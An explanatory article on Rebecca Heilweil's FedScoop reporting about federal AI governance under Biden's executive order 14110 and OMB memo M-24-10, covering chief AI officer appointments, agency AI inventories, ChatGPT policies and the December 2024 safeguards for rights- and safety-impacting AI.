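# Rebecca Heilweil's reporting on Biden's AI executive order, the OMB memo and chief AI officers

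## The reporter, the executive order and the agencies it bound

Rebecca Heilweil is a journalist who reported for FedScoop, a trade publication on US government technology, until September 2025. Much of her work there covered what federal agencies did after the White House told them to govern their own use of artificial intelligence. President Biden gave the main instruction in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to federal agencies, turned part of the order into detailed rules in memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and OMB replaced the memo that April.

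Before she wrote about the government, Heilweil covered AI, algorithms and automation for the Open Sourced project at Recode, Vox's technology site, according to her Wisconsin Public Radio contributor page, WPR's *Rebecca Heilweil*. FedScoop then hired her to cover IT and technology policy at agencies including NASA and the Department of Transportation, according to Talking Biz News' *FedScoop hires Heilweil as tech reporter*. She left to become a senior writer at the business magazine Fast Company, as Roush reported in *Fast Company hires Heilweil as senior writer* (2025), and is also writing a history of the International Space Station, due in 2027. Her author page, FedScoop's *Rebecca Heilweil*, now says she "was an investigative reporter".

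Her list of articles on Authory, a portfolio site, runs to late November 2026. It includes a story based on nearly 1,000 complaints about SpaceX's Starlink service and another for which Fast Company assembled a database of employees at Jeff Bezos's AI startup, Prometheus. She had worked in a similar way at FedScoop, gathering scattered records and arranging them so that readers could compare them. She shared the federal AI beat there with Madison Alder, and the two shared bylines on several of the main stories, so the coverage is better read as the work of a small newsroom than of one person.

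### What an order and a memo can require

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can tell a department to appoint an official, publish a list or stop using a piece of software, because department heads already answer to the president. An order cannot change a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a successor can cancel it without Congress. Drafters usually close an order with clauses acknowledging such limits. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of June 2026, ends with typical clauses requiring agencies to carry it out consistently with applicable law and within available appropriations, and specifying that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States.

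Because of that last clause, a citizen normally cannot sue an agency solely for ignoring an order. Compliance depends on the White House pressing its own departments, while Congress, auditors and reporters watch.

It is not surprising that agencies were slow to catalogue their software, since even a very simple order can take effect unevenly. In September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Existing laws kept their old wording, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). More than two months later some agencies were still writing "AI", as Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

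An OMB memo ranks one level below an executive order and is much more detailed. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst call such memos "intermediate instruments". They argue that a memo has to be specific enough for agencies to follow and for OMB to check, but general enough to cover both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo while working in the White House science office, so their account of its origins is well informed, but their high opinion of it is not neutral.

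OMB wrote M-24-10 in response to requirements from Congress as well as Biden's order. Friedler and Selbst explain that Congress had already told OMB to produce such guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and again two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. Revoking the order therefore left OMB's statutory duty in place. Federal AI requirements come from many sources. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, set out to list them in 2025, it reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents.

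The memo directs agencies and affects companies only indirectly. Its rules also cover AI that an agency buys or that someone else runs on its behalf, and the agency has to make sure that what it acquires complies. A contractor that breaks the rules may lose the work, but it has not broken a law on AI by doing so.

### The government's own AI, and everybody else's

Executive Order 14110 is probably best remembered for its provisions on AI companies. The text, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), opens with eight principles, ranging from security to workers' rights, and then assigns tasks to federal agencies. Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to write guidelines for developing safe AI systems and for red-teaming them, which means making organised attempts to find their flaws. These guidelines were advisory, with the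 stated aim of promoting "consensus industry standards". A tougher provision in the same section used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Biden needed a statute because a president cannot impose duties on a private firm by order alone.

The seventh principle concerned "the risks from the Federal Government's own use of AI". Biden told OMB to write guidance with minimum safeguards for government uses that affect people's rights or safety. Within 60 days of OMB's final guidance, each agency had to name a chief AI officer (CAIO) to promote AI and manage its risks. The order also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. In *The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know*, Martorana, the federal chief information officer, and Stosz, her director of AI, reasoned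 that the government has "a distinct responsibility to identify and manage AI risks" when AI shapes decisions with consequences for people's lives.

FedScoop's stories on chief AI officers, inventories and agency chatbot rules cover this half of the order. The technology was often far from the frontier. OMB's definition of AI excludes no system for being too simple, so it includes the logistic regression models (a decades-old statistical method) that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' health risks. Friedler and Selbst single out that example, and it is a good one, because a crude model that helps decide who gets care can do more harm than a sophisticated one that drafts e-mails.

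The order covered executive departments and agencies but not independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission. Reporters and auditors mostly worked from a shorter list, the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, known as the CFO Act agencies. They are the fifteen cabinet departments and nine others, including NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Social Security Administration. The list is short enough for two reporters to contact every agency on it, and it covers most of the government by size and budget. FedScoop looked only occasionally at the dozens of smaller agencies outside it.

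### The order that came first

The requirement that federal agencies list their AI uses predates Biden's presidency. Trump introduced it in Executive Order 13960, which he signed in December 2020, near the end of his first term. The order exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Every other agency it covered had to compile an inventory of its current and planned AI uses, check them against the order's principles, share the inventory with other agencies and publish the non-sensitive part every year. Each also had to designate a "responsible AI official" to oversee the principles.

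Christie Lawrence, an affiliate of Stanford's RegLab, told FedScoop that this order, unlike the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, carried the force of law. Agencies did not treat it as very urgent. The council of federal chief information officers set 22 March 2022 as the date for exchanging first inventories, but the Department of Education did not finish its first until February 2023. The council's public guidance for 2023 gave no date. These details come from FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*, a review of the large agencies' inventories from the summer of 2023. Some agencies gave a contact person for each use, while others gave a name and a summary.

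Lynne Parker, who had helped draft the order in the Trump White House, described the progress more favorably when she testified to the Senate that May, saying that twenty departments and agencies had catalogued their uses (Parker, 2023). She later called the inventories "spotty" and "inconsistent" in FedScoop's *Ex-White House official says improved artificial intelligence inventories could help OMB guidance*. The twenty lists existed, but nobody could combine them into a total. *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), likewise cites earlier assessments that found "weak and inconsistent implementation" of the AI directives that came before Biden's.

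Agencies were thus still carrying out the previous order when Biden issued his in October 2023. OMB released draft guidance at about the same time, invited public comment and issued the final memo the following March. Within three days of the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025, Trump signed a replacement, number 14179. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, followed on 3 April and kept much of the earlier memo's structure. The 2020 order, Executive Order 13960, outlasted these changes, and the catalogue entry for the Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, renamed in line with 2026 usage, still cites it as one of its grounds.

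### How the reporters worked

FedScoop's basic method was to put much the same questions to every large agency and publish who answered what. For *Here's who's responsible for AI in federal agencies*, published on 28 November 2023, Heilweil and Alder asked CFO Act agencies to name their chief AI officers, and FedScoop updated a table as the names came in. For *How risky is ChatGPT?*, published on 5 February 2024, they asked whether an agency had a policy on generative AI, whether it had assessed the risks, whether it had a closed environment for testing, and what dealings it had with the companies selling the tools. A note under the resulting table named the departments that had not replied: Commerce, Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Transportation and Treasury.

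The US Agency for International Development and the Interior Department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment on generative AI, but FedScoop obtained both agencies' written instructions to staff under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The law lets anyone request documents from an agency, which must release them or cite a legal exemption. Without these documents, both agencies might have appeared to have no policy.

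Agencies also edit their web pages, sometimes without announcing it, and the reporters compared versions. The Transportation Department's inventory once listed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as using ChatGPT to help write code. After FedScoop asked about the entry, the department deleted it and the FAA said it had been an error, according to FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*. Heilweil's author page lists a story on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adding some uses to its inventory and removing references to others. For FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*, of 16 August 2023, she and Alder used a web-watching tool on AI.gov, the site meant to gather every agency's inventory. The tool indicated that the inventories of NASA and the federal personnel office had gone up only that morning.

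A deleted entry shows that the public record changed, but it is weaker evidence of why. The FAA entry had included details, such as that the use had been in production for less than a year. Either someone had described a use that did not exist, or a real use had been removed from the list, and outsiders had only the agency's word for which. Other deletions look innocent. For example, the State Department removed a forecasting pilot that it had already told FedScoop it had shut down, according to FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*. OMB declined to comment on the removals.

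The 2023 review also compared each inventory with what the same agency had disclosed elsewhere. The Transportation Security Administration listed only a COVID-19 risk program and left out its facial recognition, an omission that is hard to excuse. HUD reported no AI at all, although a report from early 2020 had identified a prototype chatbot there. That omission is less clearly an error, since the prototype may have been abandoned by 2023. The EPA said it had left out projects because they were still in development. The rules exempted research and development but required agencies to list "planned" uses, and they did not clearly distinguish between the two.

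In December 2023 GAO published a review of the 23 civilian CFO Act agencies, for which it had analysed the data behind their inventories and interviewed officials. It recommended that fifteen of them bring their inventories into line with the guidance. This is good support for FedScoop's finding that the inventories were patchy, which its reporters had reached with less access, from public pages and press offices.

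Neither the tables nor the comparisons could show what an agency had chosen to withhold from its inventory. John Davisson, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told FedScoop that agencies interpret the exemptions for themselves and that the public cannot test those decisions as easily as it can under FOIA. Agencies did sometimes disclose more when FedScoop asked. The National Archives did not announce that it would post its inventory until FedScoop asked about the requirement, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, conceded that it had not yet designated a responsible AI official.

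DHS and the EPA would not confirm who their responsible officials were. An agency that does not confirm a name might never have appointed anyone, or might have given the name to OMB and seen no reason to share it with the press. The 2020 order required agencies to report the names to OMB but not to the public. According to FedScoop, Stanford researchers complained in December 2022 that this made it difficult to tell whether agencies had complied.

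## Asking agencies who their chief AI officers were and how they treated ChatGPT

Biden's order merged the role of responsible AI official, which dated from 2020, into a more senior post, the chief AI officer. OMB's memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), gave each agency head 60 days, until 27 May 2024, to designate one. The memo also applied to the independent regulatory agencies that the order had left out, because the statutes behind the memo define "agency" more broadly.

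OMB listed 21 duties for chief AI officers (CAIOs). Ten were about coordination: the CAIO advised the head of the agency, maintained the AI use case inventory, wrote the agency's plan for complying with the memo and worked out the cost with the chief financial officer. Four were about promoting AI, including advocating for its benefits inside the agency and to the public. The other seven were about risk. The CAIO ran the program for finding and managing risky uses, could waive some safeguards for a particular use, and had to set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules.

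One person was therefore supposed to promote AI to colleagues and also to stop them from using it. Combining the roles makes some sense, since staff have little reason to bring their plans early to an official who can only refuse them. But an advocate may be slow to find fault with a favorite project. Large agencies also had to set up an AI governance board, which met at least quarterly, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The deputy secretary chaired it and the CAIO was vice-chair.

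At CFO Act agencies, the CAIO had to be a senior executive. At other agencies, the CAIO had to be at least a GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale. OMB let agencies give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer (CIO) or chief data officer, if that person had "significant expertise in AI".

Agencies had to give OMB the name of their chief AI officer and report any change or vacancy within 30 days. Some members of the public asked OMB to require each agency's compliance plan to name the officer responsible for each part. OMB declined in its reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), saying that a fixed public list would confuse readers as staff changed positions.

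### The answers in November 2023

Six months before the deadline for naming chief AI officers, Heilweil and Alder asked the CFO Act agencies who theirs were. OMB (2023) had released the memo for comment at the start of that month. It already included the 60-day rule, but it was still a draft, so agencies that had not yet chosen an officer were not violating the rule.

FedScoop found that the Departments of Health and Human Services and Homeland Security had publicly known chief AI officers (CAIOs) before Biden signed the order. Education, HUD, the General Services Administration and the National Science Foundation were among the agencies that gave a name when reporters asked. Other agencies indicated that they would wait for OMB to finish its guidance. Waiting was defensible because OMB's final memo required agencies that already had a CAIO to reconsider whether that person had enough authority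 or whether they needed a new one.

The replies about the older post, the responsible official for the 2020 order, were less satisfactory. An OMB spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that the CAIO would also hold that post under the draft. DHS refused to confirm who its earlier official was, which is puzzling because its CIO, Eric Hysen, had been its public CAIO since September.

Without the earlier names, outsiders also could not tell whether the duties of the 2020 post had passed to the new officer or lapsed. MeriTalk reported that Kevin Walsh, a director of IT and cybersecurity at GAO, the federal audit agency, said in the autumn of 2024 that it was "still not clear" to him whether the two posts were the same. FedScoop had published OMB's answer to that question almost a year earlier.

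Heilweil and Alder wrote that the new officials would hold "an enormous amount of power". On paper they did, because they could waive safeguards and keep non-compliant software out of use. Walsh doubted that all of them would have that power in practice. He joked that some CAIOs might report to the "senior deputy under secretary of, you know, basement management", and argued that they needed to be included in agency decisions before they could change anything. The memo's duties would have little effect at an agency where the CAIO could not meet with the people who ran the programs.

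### One official with two titles

The appointments Heilweil covered that winter show how agencies filled the post so quickly. Heilweil (2023), in *Department of Education names chief AI officer*, reported that the job had gone to Vijay Sharma, already the department's responsible AI official. FedScoop noted, citing his LinkedIn page, that he had been its chief technology officer for more than eight years. The department had publicly disclosed only one use of AI, so it would have struggled to justify a full-time executive to oversee it.

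In another FedScoop story, Heilweil reported that the Social Security Administration had made Brian Peltier its acting CAIO. She also covered Dorothy Aronson's appointment at the NSF, which uses AI in its own offices and funds much of the university research on it. Aronson and Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a special assistant to the director, told Axios the following May that Aronson handled the internal work while deBlanc-Knowles looked after the outward-facing work. Aronson's biggest difficulty by then was finding people who knew enough about data, privacy, law and technology.

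Arrangements like Sharma's, which officials call "dual-hatting", became the norm. Some commenters on OMB's draft accepted dual-hatting only as a stopgap until agencies could create AI offices with dedicated leaders. OMB let agencies choose because they differ so much in size, mission and budget.

In anonymous interviews for the Stanford study *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), several CAIOs defended giving the role to officials who already held other posts. They said that time and money were short and that an insider already knew the agency's systems, its data and whom to call. One thought organizations might resist adding another standalone top executive. Others pointed out that a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time job. Taka Ariga, who held three posts at once at the Office of Personnel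 Management (OPM), including CAIO, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* that combining them can speed up decisions where data and AI overlap.

The obvious objection to giving the CAIO role to someone with another job is lack of time. Ariga conceded that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not". Hysen told Axios in May 2024 that AI was taking up more than half of his working time, while he was still CIO of one of the government's largest departments. CAIOs at larger agencies told Wang and colleagues that they could see the benefits of a dedicated post, since questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press alone could overwhelm someone with another job. Walsh asked whether a part-time CAIO would "cut the mustard" when the task was to keep unsuitable AI out of an agency.

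The survey evidence on which work suffers when officials hold two roles is thin. Nick Hart, president of the nonprofit Data Foundation, told GovCIO that work with companies and the public had declined significantly, and he blamed the merging of roles. His foundation and Deloitte had sent their questionnaire to 189 data chiefs and similar officials, and 12% completed it, or about 23 people. Of the data chiefs who answered, 30% were also chief AI officers. That is far too few people to separate the effect of a second title from everything else that happened to federal agencies in 2025.

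Concern about the officers' expertise may be better founded. Wang and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 80 CAIOs and found that 45 had identifiable experience in technology outside government, though only a minority of those had worked specifically on AI. Three held doctorates in computer science. These numbers are hard to reconcile with a rule that an existing official could take the job only with significant AI expertise, although public biographies are incomplete (the researchers found no educational record for 14 of the 80) and a good manager can hire specialists. One interviewee also felt that the interagency council of CAIOs knew too little about AI.

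The Justice Department was the clearest exception. It hired Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor of computer science and public affairs, as both CAIO and chief science and technology adviser, according to Axios' *AI's hot new job now belongs to everyone* (2024). Wang and colleagues found no other agency that had hired its CAIO from outside government. They thought the lack of outside hires conflicted with the administration's "AI Talent Surge", a campaign to recruit specialists into the civil service.

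The argument for giving the chief AI officer role to someone who already has another job seems sound for small agencies. It is much weaker for a department such as Homeland Security, where AI could clearly have occupied one executive full time. Nextgov/FCW's *The Rise of the Chief AI Officer* (2024) found some agencies with a standalone post, but only nine of the 80 CAIOs in the Stanford study had no other executive or administrative role.

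### Checking the appointments

Many agencies still had no chief AI officer in February 2024, according to Axios. An OMB spokesperson later told Axios that all 24 CFO Act agencies and dozens of smaller ones had named theirs by the May deadline. OMB was reporting on its own program, but it also released the names, so outsiders could check them. MeriTalk listed the 24 officers and counted 31 more at smaller agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, both independent regulators.

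Four of the 24 officers on the roster were only acting. Some of the early answers had quickly gone out of date, so a table of names like FedScoop's needed constant updating. Education now listed Gary Stevens instead of Sharma. HHS had Micky Tripathi as acting CAIO, a post Greg Singleton had held when FedScoop contacted the department about generative AI that winter. Members of Congress meanwhile introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would have written the post into law and so protected it if a president cancelled the order.

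GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) did not test whether each agency had appointed a CAIO, since that deadline came two months after the review's cut-off. GAO examined 13 of the order's more than 100 requirements, choosing ones that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had a clear product to inspect. These tasks fell to central offices such as OMB and OPM. OMB, for example, had to issue the memo and convene the council of CAIOs, which it did on 12 December 2023. After reading documents and interviewing officials, GAO concluded that all 13 requirements had been met as of June, though not always on time. GSA, for instance, issued a framework due in January only on 27 June.

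Wang and colleagues searched official websites for the CAIO of each of 266 agencies, using what was public on 20 October 2024, and found 80, or 30%. That figure makes disclosure look worse than it was, because many of the 266 are bureaus inside larger departments, and it was not entirely clear whether each bureau needed its own CAIO. When the researchers counted only parent agencies, 76% had disclosed one. All 24 CFO Act agencies had done so, as had nine of the eleven other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. The remaining gap is among the smaller agencies, which FedScoop seldom covered. The researchers measured only public disclosure, so some of the missing agencies may have given OMB a name without publishing it.

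The same study covered the compliance plans that agencies had to post by 24 September 2024, 180 days after the memo. An agency that neither used nor expected to use AI could post a statement saying so instead. By 20 October, 42 agencies had published plans and 13 had published such statements. All 24 CFO Act agencies had posted plans, five of them late. Six of the eleven other large agencies had posted a plan or statement, three of them late, which brought the total to 30 of 35, or 86%. Only five of 40 agencies had published the plans required by a 2019 AI order.

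Wang and colleagues scored the 42 published plans on 18 criteria, which they had to reconstruct from passages of OMB's template that agencies had quoted. Thirty-seven plans mentioned a governance body, but only 14 explained how the body would achieve what the agency expected of it. Thirty-one described a process for collecting AI uses from across the agency, but only 21, half of the total, described steps to make sure that the inventory was complete. Those steps matter more because earlier inventories had omissions.

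A lack of money may explain some of this. In its plan, the Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. About a third of agencies asked Congress specifically for AI money in their 2025 budget requests. Those that sought funds for a CAIO's office wanted $270,000 on average, enough for perhaps one or two people. The Defense Department, by contrast, proposed $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer.

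FedScoop's November 2023 reporting that a few agencies had named chief AI officers and many were still waiting was accurate at the time, but it was out of date for the large agencies within six months. The appointments were a success by the standards of earlier AI directives. Neither the roster nor the audit could show whether the people appointed had the time and standing to do 21 jobs.

### Rules on ChatGPT, 2023 to early 2024

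Most agencies had to decide what to do about ChatGPT before they had a chief AI officer. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and by the following summer the EPA, NASA, GSA and Veterans Affairs had issued instructions to staff. By FedScoop's February 2024 survey, most civilian CFO Act agencies had written guidance, adopted a policy or temporarily blocked such tools.

Agencies' blocks on ChatGPT and similar tools varied. Social Security did not respond to FedScoop's questions, but FedScoop learned from a 2023 agency report that it had temporarily blocked generative AI on agency devices. The Energy Department had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, with exceptions for staff who needed it, and had set up a closed environment for testing. ChatGPT and similar software were unavailable on the Veterans Affairs network, under guidance that built on an existing ban on putting sensitive data into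 unapproved systems. GSA blocked outside tools on government devices but let staff use public models for research if they entered only public information or general queries.

These agencies were mostly worried about what employees might type into chatbots. A benefits officer who pastes a claimant's medical history into a public chatbot, for example, sends it to a private company. Interior told staff not to disclose non-public data to any system the department had not authorized, and USAID discouraged its staff from entering private data. GSA and NASA also did not allow the output of language models to be used in production workflows.

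Homeland Security built its policy around the same concern, but the policy was much more permissive. It conditionally approved four commercial tools: ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Employees had to seek approval, take training and use only public information. Hysen told FedScoop that he saw "clear demand" among staff for ChatGPT and Claude 2. He also said, in a separate FedScoop story, that the department had drawn on Biden's order and OMB's draft memo in writing the policy. The policy is dated 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed the order, so the department had presumably seen both documents in draft.

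The Agriculture Department, by contrast, rated the risk of ChatGPT as "high" in March 2023. Its interim guidance that October prohibited employees and contractors from using generative AI in an official capacity or on government equipment, and set up a board to review proposed uses. OpenAI disputed the relevance of a vulnerability cited in the department's assessment. The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it could still have been right about the vulnerability. Even then, staff might have entered confidential data into ChatGPT, which is a risk with any outside service.

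The two departments had set nearly opposite rules for much the same product. This must be partly because they had no common federal standard for weighing the risk. Biden's order gave only general advice. It discouraged outright bans and encouraged agencies to limit access where necessary, write guidelines for particular uses and negotiate suitable terms of service with vendors. Several of the restrictions were older than the order. The EPA, which had prohibited the tools in May 2023 while it reviewed them, told FedScoop that it would write a more formal policy in line with the order. Most of the blocks were temporary or allowed exceptions, so few were outright bans.

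FedScoop's table records agencies' official rules but doesn't show how many employees followed them. Blocking ChatGPT on an agency's network doesn't stop employees from using it on their own phones. The table's evidence also ranges from internal documents that reporters obtained under FOIA to a spokesperson's summary. The Small Business Administration, for instance, discussed its work on AI without saying whether it had a policy on generative AI.

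The rules are now out of date, as are the versions of the tools that Homeland Security approved. Some of the rules had already changed by the time of the agencies' compliance plans in late 2024. Of the 42 agencies with plans, 25 reported internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards worked in practice, according to Wang and colleagues. Social Security was still blocking general staff access to outside services. The State Department required a human to review everything the tools produced.

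Homeland Security had moved on to building its own internal chatbot, DHSChat. In *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, Boyce (2024) announced that the department had launched it that December for roughly 19,000 headquarters employees and selected users in ten of its operating agencies.

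## The risk rules for AI affecting rights and safety, and the December 2024 deadline

Agencies wrote their chatbot rules mainly to keep confidential data from leaking. OMB wrote the risk rules in M-24-10 to protect members of the public affected by agencies' AI, such as a veteran whose suicide risk is scored by software or a traveler whose face is checked by a camera at the airport. OMB gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt a set of safeguards for such uses or stop using the AI.

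### Which uses counted

OMB defined two categories, and a single use of AI can fall into both. AI is rights-impacting if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organization. The decision or action must also have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, liberties or privacy; their equal opportunities, for instance in housing or employment; or their access to critical government services. AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

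It can be hard to say whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. If software flags a tax return and an auditor then examines it, the auditor makes the decision, but might never have opened the return without the flag. OMB settled many such cases in advance by listing 14 purposes that affect rights and 14 that affect safety, and agencies had to presume that AI used for any of them met the definition. The rights list includes choosing whom to audit, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, screening tenants and hiring. The safety list includes moving vehicles, detecting weapons, and controlling dams and power grids, and medical diagnosis is on both lists.

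Some commenters on the draft wanted a complete list, and others wanted risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected both ideas, reasoning that the risk of a use depends heavily on its context. That is sensible, but it left a lot to each agency's judgment.

Much of that judgment belonged to the CAIO, the only person in the agency who could decide that a use on one of the lists did not meet the definition. That decision exempted the use from all the safeguards. The CAIO had to support it with a written risk assessment of the particular system in its particular setting, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons.

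The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, uses facial recognition at airport checkpoints to check travelers' identities. The rights list includes "one-to-many" identification in publicly accessible spaces, which means searching for a face among stored images of many people. Software that only compares a traveler with the photo on their own ID falls outside that entry. It could still meet the general definition, because a failed match could affect someone's access to transportation, which OMB listed as a critical service. To exclude the system from the rules, the department's CAIO would have had to show that the match was not a principal basis for letting people through, perhaps because an officer checked every result.

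### The safeguards at the checkpoint

OMB set nine minimum practices for both categories, three of which an agency had to complete before using the AI. The first was an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, possible failures and data quality. For the checkpoint, TSA might measure the benefit in shorter waits and ask whether the images used to develop the software resembled the people who fly. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

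The second practice was testing under realistic conditions, which for a camera would mean testing it in a terminal's lighting and crowds. If a vendor refused to share its code or data, the agency could feed the system its own examples and observe the results. A reviewer who had not helped develop the system then had to examine the assessment and the test results.

The remaining six practices applied for as long as the system ran:

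- monitoring it for declining performance and for attacks
- reviewing its risks at least once a year and after any significant change, with fresh tests
- fixing new risks, or stopping use if they stayed too high
- training the staff who operate it, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence
- identifying decisions that the AI must not make without extra human oversight
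- telling the public about it in plain language

At the checkpoint, the last of these would mean a readable entry in the department's inventory and timely notice to travelers, such as a sign in front of the camera.

Rights-impacting AI had to meet six more requirements. Before using the system, TSA would have to test whether it made more mistakes with some demographic groups than others, reduce any harmful disparity, and consult the communities affected. Afterwards it would have to keep watching for discrimination, notify people when the AI contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to have a human reconsider it. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions.

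The sixth was the right to opt out in favor of a human. In its fact sheet on the memo, the White House promised that travelers would "continue to have the ability to opt out" of TSA's facial recognition without being delayed or losing their place in line. FedScoop's *White House unveils AI governance policy focused on risks, transparency* repeated the promise. The word "continue" implies that travelers could already decline the scan, so the memo would have protected an existing choice.

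OMB's rule was weaker than the promise. It required agencies to offer a prominent and convenient way to opt out "where practicable" and did not mention queues. A CAIO could waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or if opt-outs would cause the agency undue hardship. Agencies also did not have to offer an opt-out for AI they used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct a criminal investigation.

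### The timetable and the ways to get more time

OMB's draft had set a deadline of 1 August 2024 for the safeguards, and the final memo moved it to 1 December. Agencies published their compliance plans in September and had until 15 October to ask for extensions. By 1 December they had to have the safeguards in place or stop using the AI, and publish their determinations and waivers. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) made the inventories due on 16 December, so outsiders could not yet consult a full list of the AI covered by the rules when they took effect.

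Only OMB could grant an extension, which gave an agency up to one more year to make a particular use of AI comply. The agency could keep using the AI in the meantime. It had to explain why it could not comply in time, how it was limiting the risks and how it would eventually meet the requirements. OMB would not renew an extension.

An agency's own CAIO could waive one or more safeguards for a particular use, but only after finding that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Commenters objected that this gave CAIOs too much discretion, and some asked for time limits. OMB instead required CAIOs to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and to publish a summary of it with the justification.

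Agencies did not need permission to use an exclusion, which exempted AI from the safeguards if the agency was only evaluating it for a possible purchase or only running it in controlled tests to meet the memo's requirements. TSA could therefore test a new camera in a laboratory under an exclusion. It would need an extension to use the camera on travelers before finishing the independent review, and a waiver to run it permanently without an opt-out.

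National security systems were exempt from the entire memo. Some commenters feared that agencies would use this exemption to shield law enforcement and immigration tools. OMB replied that Biden's order required the exemption and that federal law limits which systems qualify.

One commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using AI. In reply, OMB cited the two AI statutes behind the memo and its older power to set binding policy on government information technology. It also quoted a clause of the Advancing American AI Act that lets OMB's director address any issue relevant to ensuring "appropriate use". OMB's reading is plausible, but the clause is a catch-all and does not expressly let OMB order an agency to stop using AI. The limits of OMB's authority would have mattered most if an independent regulator had refused to comply.

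Other commenters wanted OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance. OMB would not commit to that in advance, so the consequences of missing the deadline were never very clear.

### The lists behind the rules

Agencies need complete inventories to apply safeguards to all the AI they use, and outsiders need them to check those uses. The inventories became more important in 2024, when OMB began requiring agencies to mark each use as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither, and to answer questions about the safeguards on any use that affected rights or safety. Heilweil and Alder had spent much of 2023 showing how unreliable the lists were.

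In response to Heilweil's questions that August, an OMB spokesperson told FedScoop that officials were working with agencies to "clarify the instructions and address issues with reporting". The spokesperson added that small agencies had to take part for the first time that year. Some were far behind. The Selective Service System, for example, which registers people for a possible military draft, was still preparing its first inventory. OMB also clarified that an agency with no AI had to post a statement saying so.

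Homeland Security added facial comparison and machine learning uses to its AI inventory in November 2023, according to a FedScoop story excerpted in EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023). Heilweil had covered the department's earlier additions and removals for FedScoop. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the privacy advocacy group EPIC, told FedScoop that inventories are "only as valuable as compliance with them is". The airport example supports his point, since TSA's entries that summer had not mentioned facial recognition. The department was still deleting entries in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

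Lynne Parker, who had helped draft the 2020 order, told Heilweil in a FedScoop interview that the first year's instructions were "trying to check a box", because they were meant mainly to get agencies to report something. She suggested that OMB first decide what it needed to know for its coming guidance, then have agencies sort their uses accordingly. The Energy Department's experience supports her, since it said that clearer instructions on what counted as research had helped it compile a fuller list. But Parker did not think better lists were enough, and called consistent policies on how agencies use AI "more fundamental".

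GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was a more systematic check of the fiscal 2022 inventories from the 20 large civilian agencies that had reported any AI. The inventories listed 1,241 uses, about 200 of them in operation, and agencies had cleared 888 for publication. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. Thirteen lacked required details, and nine included a total of 277 research projects that did not belong there. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development and explained that none of the options on the form fit.

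GAO and FedScoop caught partly different errors. GAO's auditors compared the entries with the instructions, a good way to find missing details and entries that should not have been included, but unlikely to uncover a system that an agency never listed. FedScoop's comparisons with other disclosures could reveal unlisted systems, but only those with some public record elsewhere.

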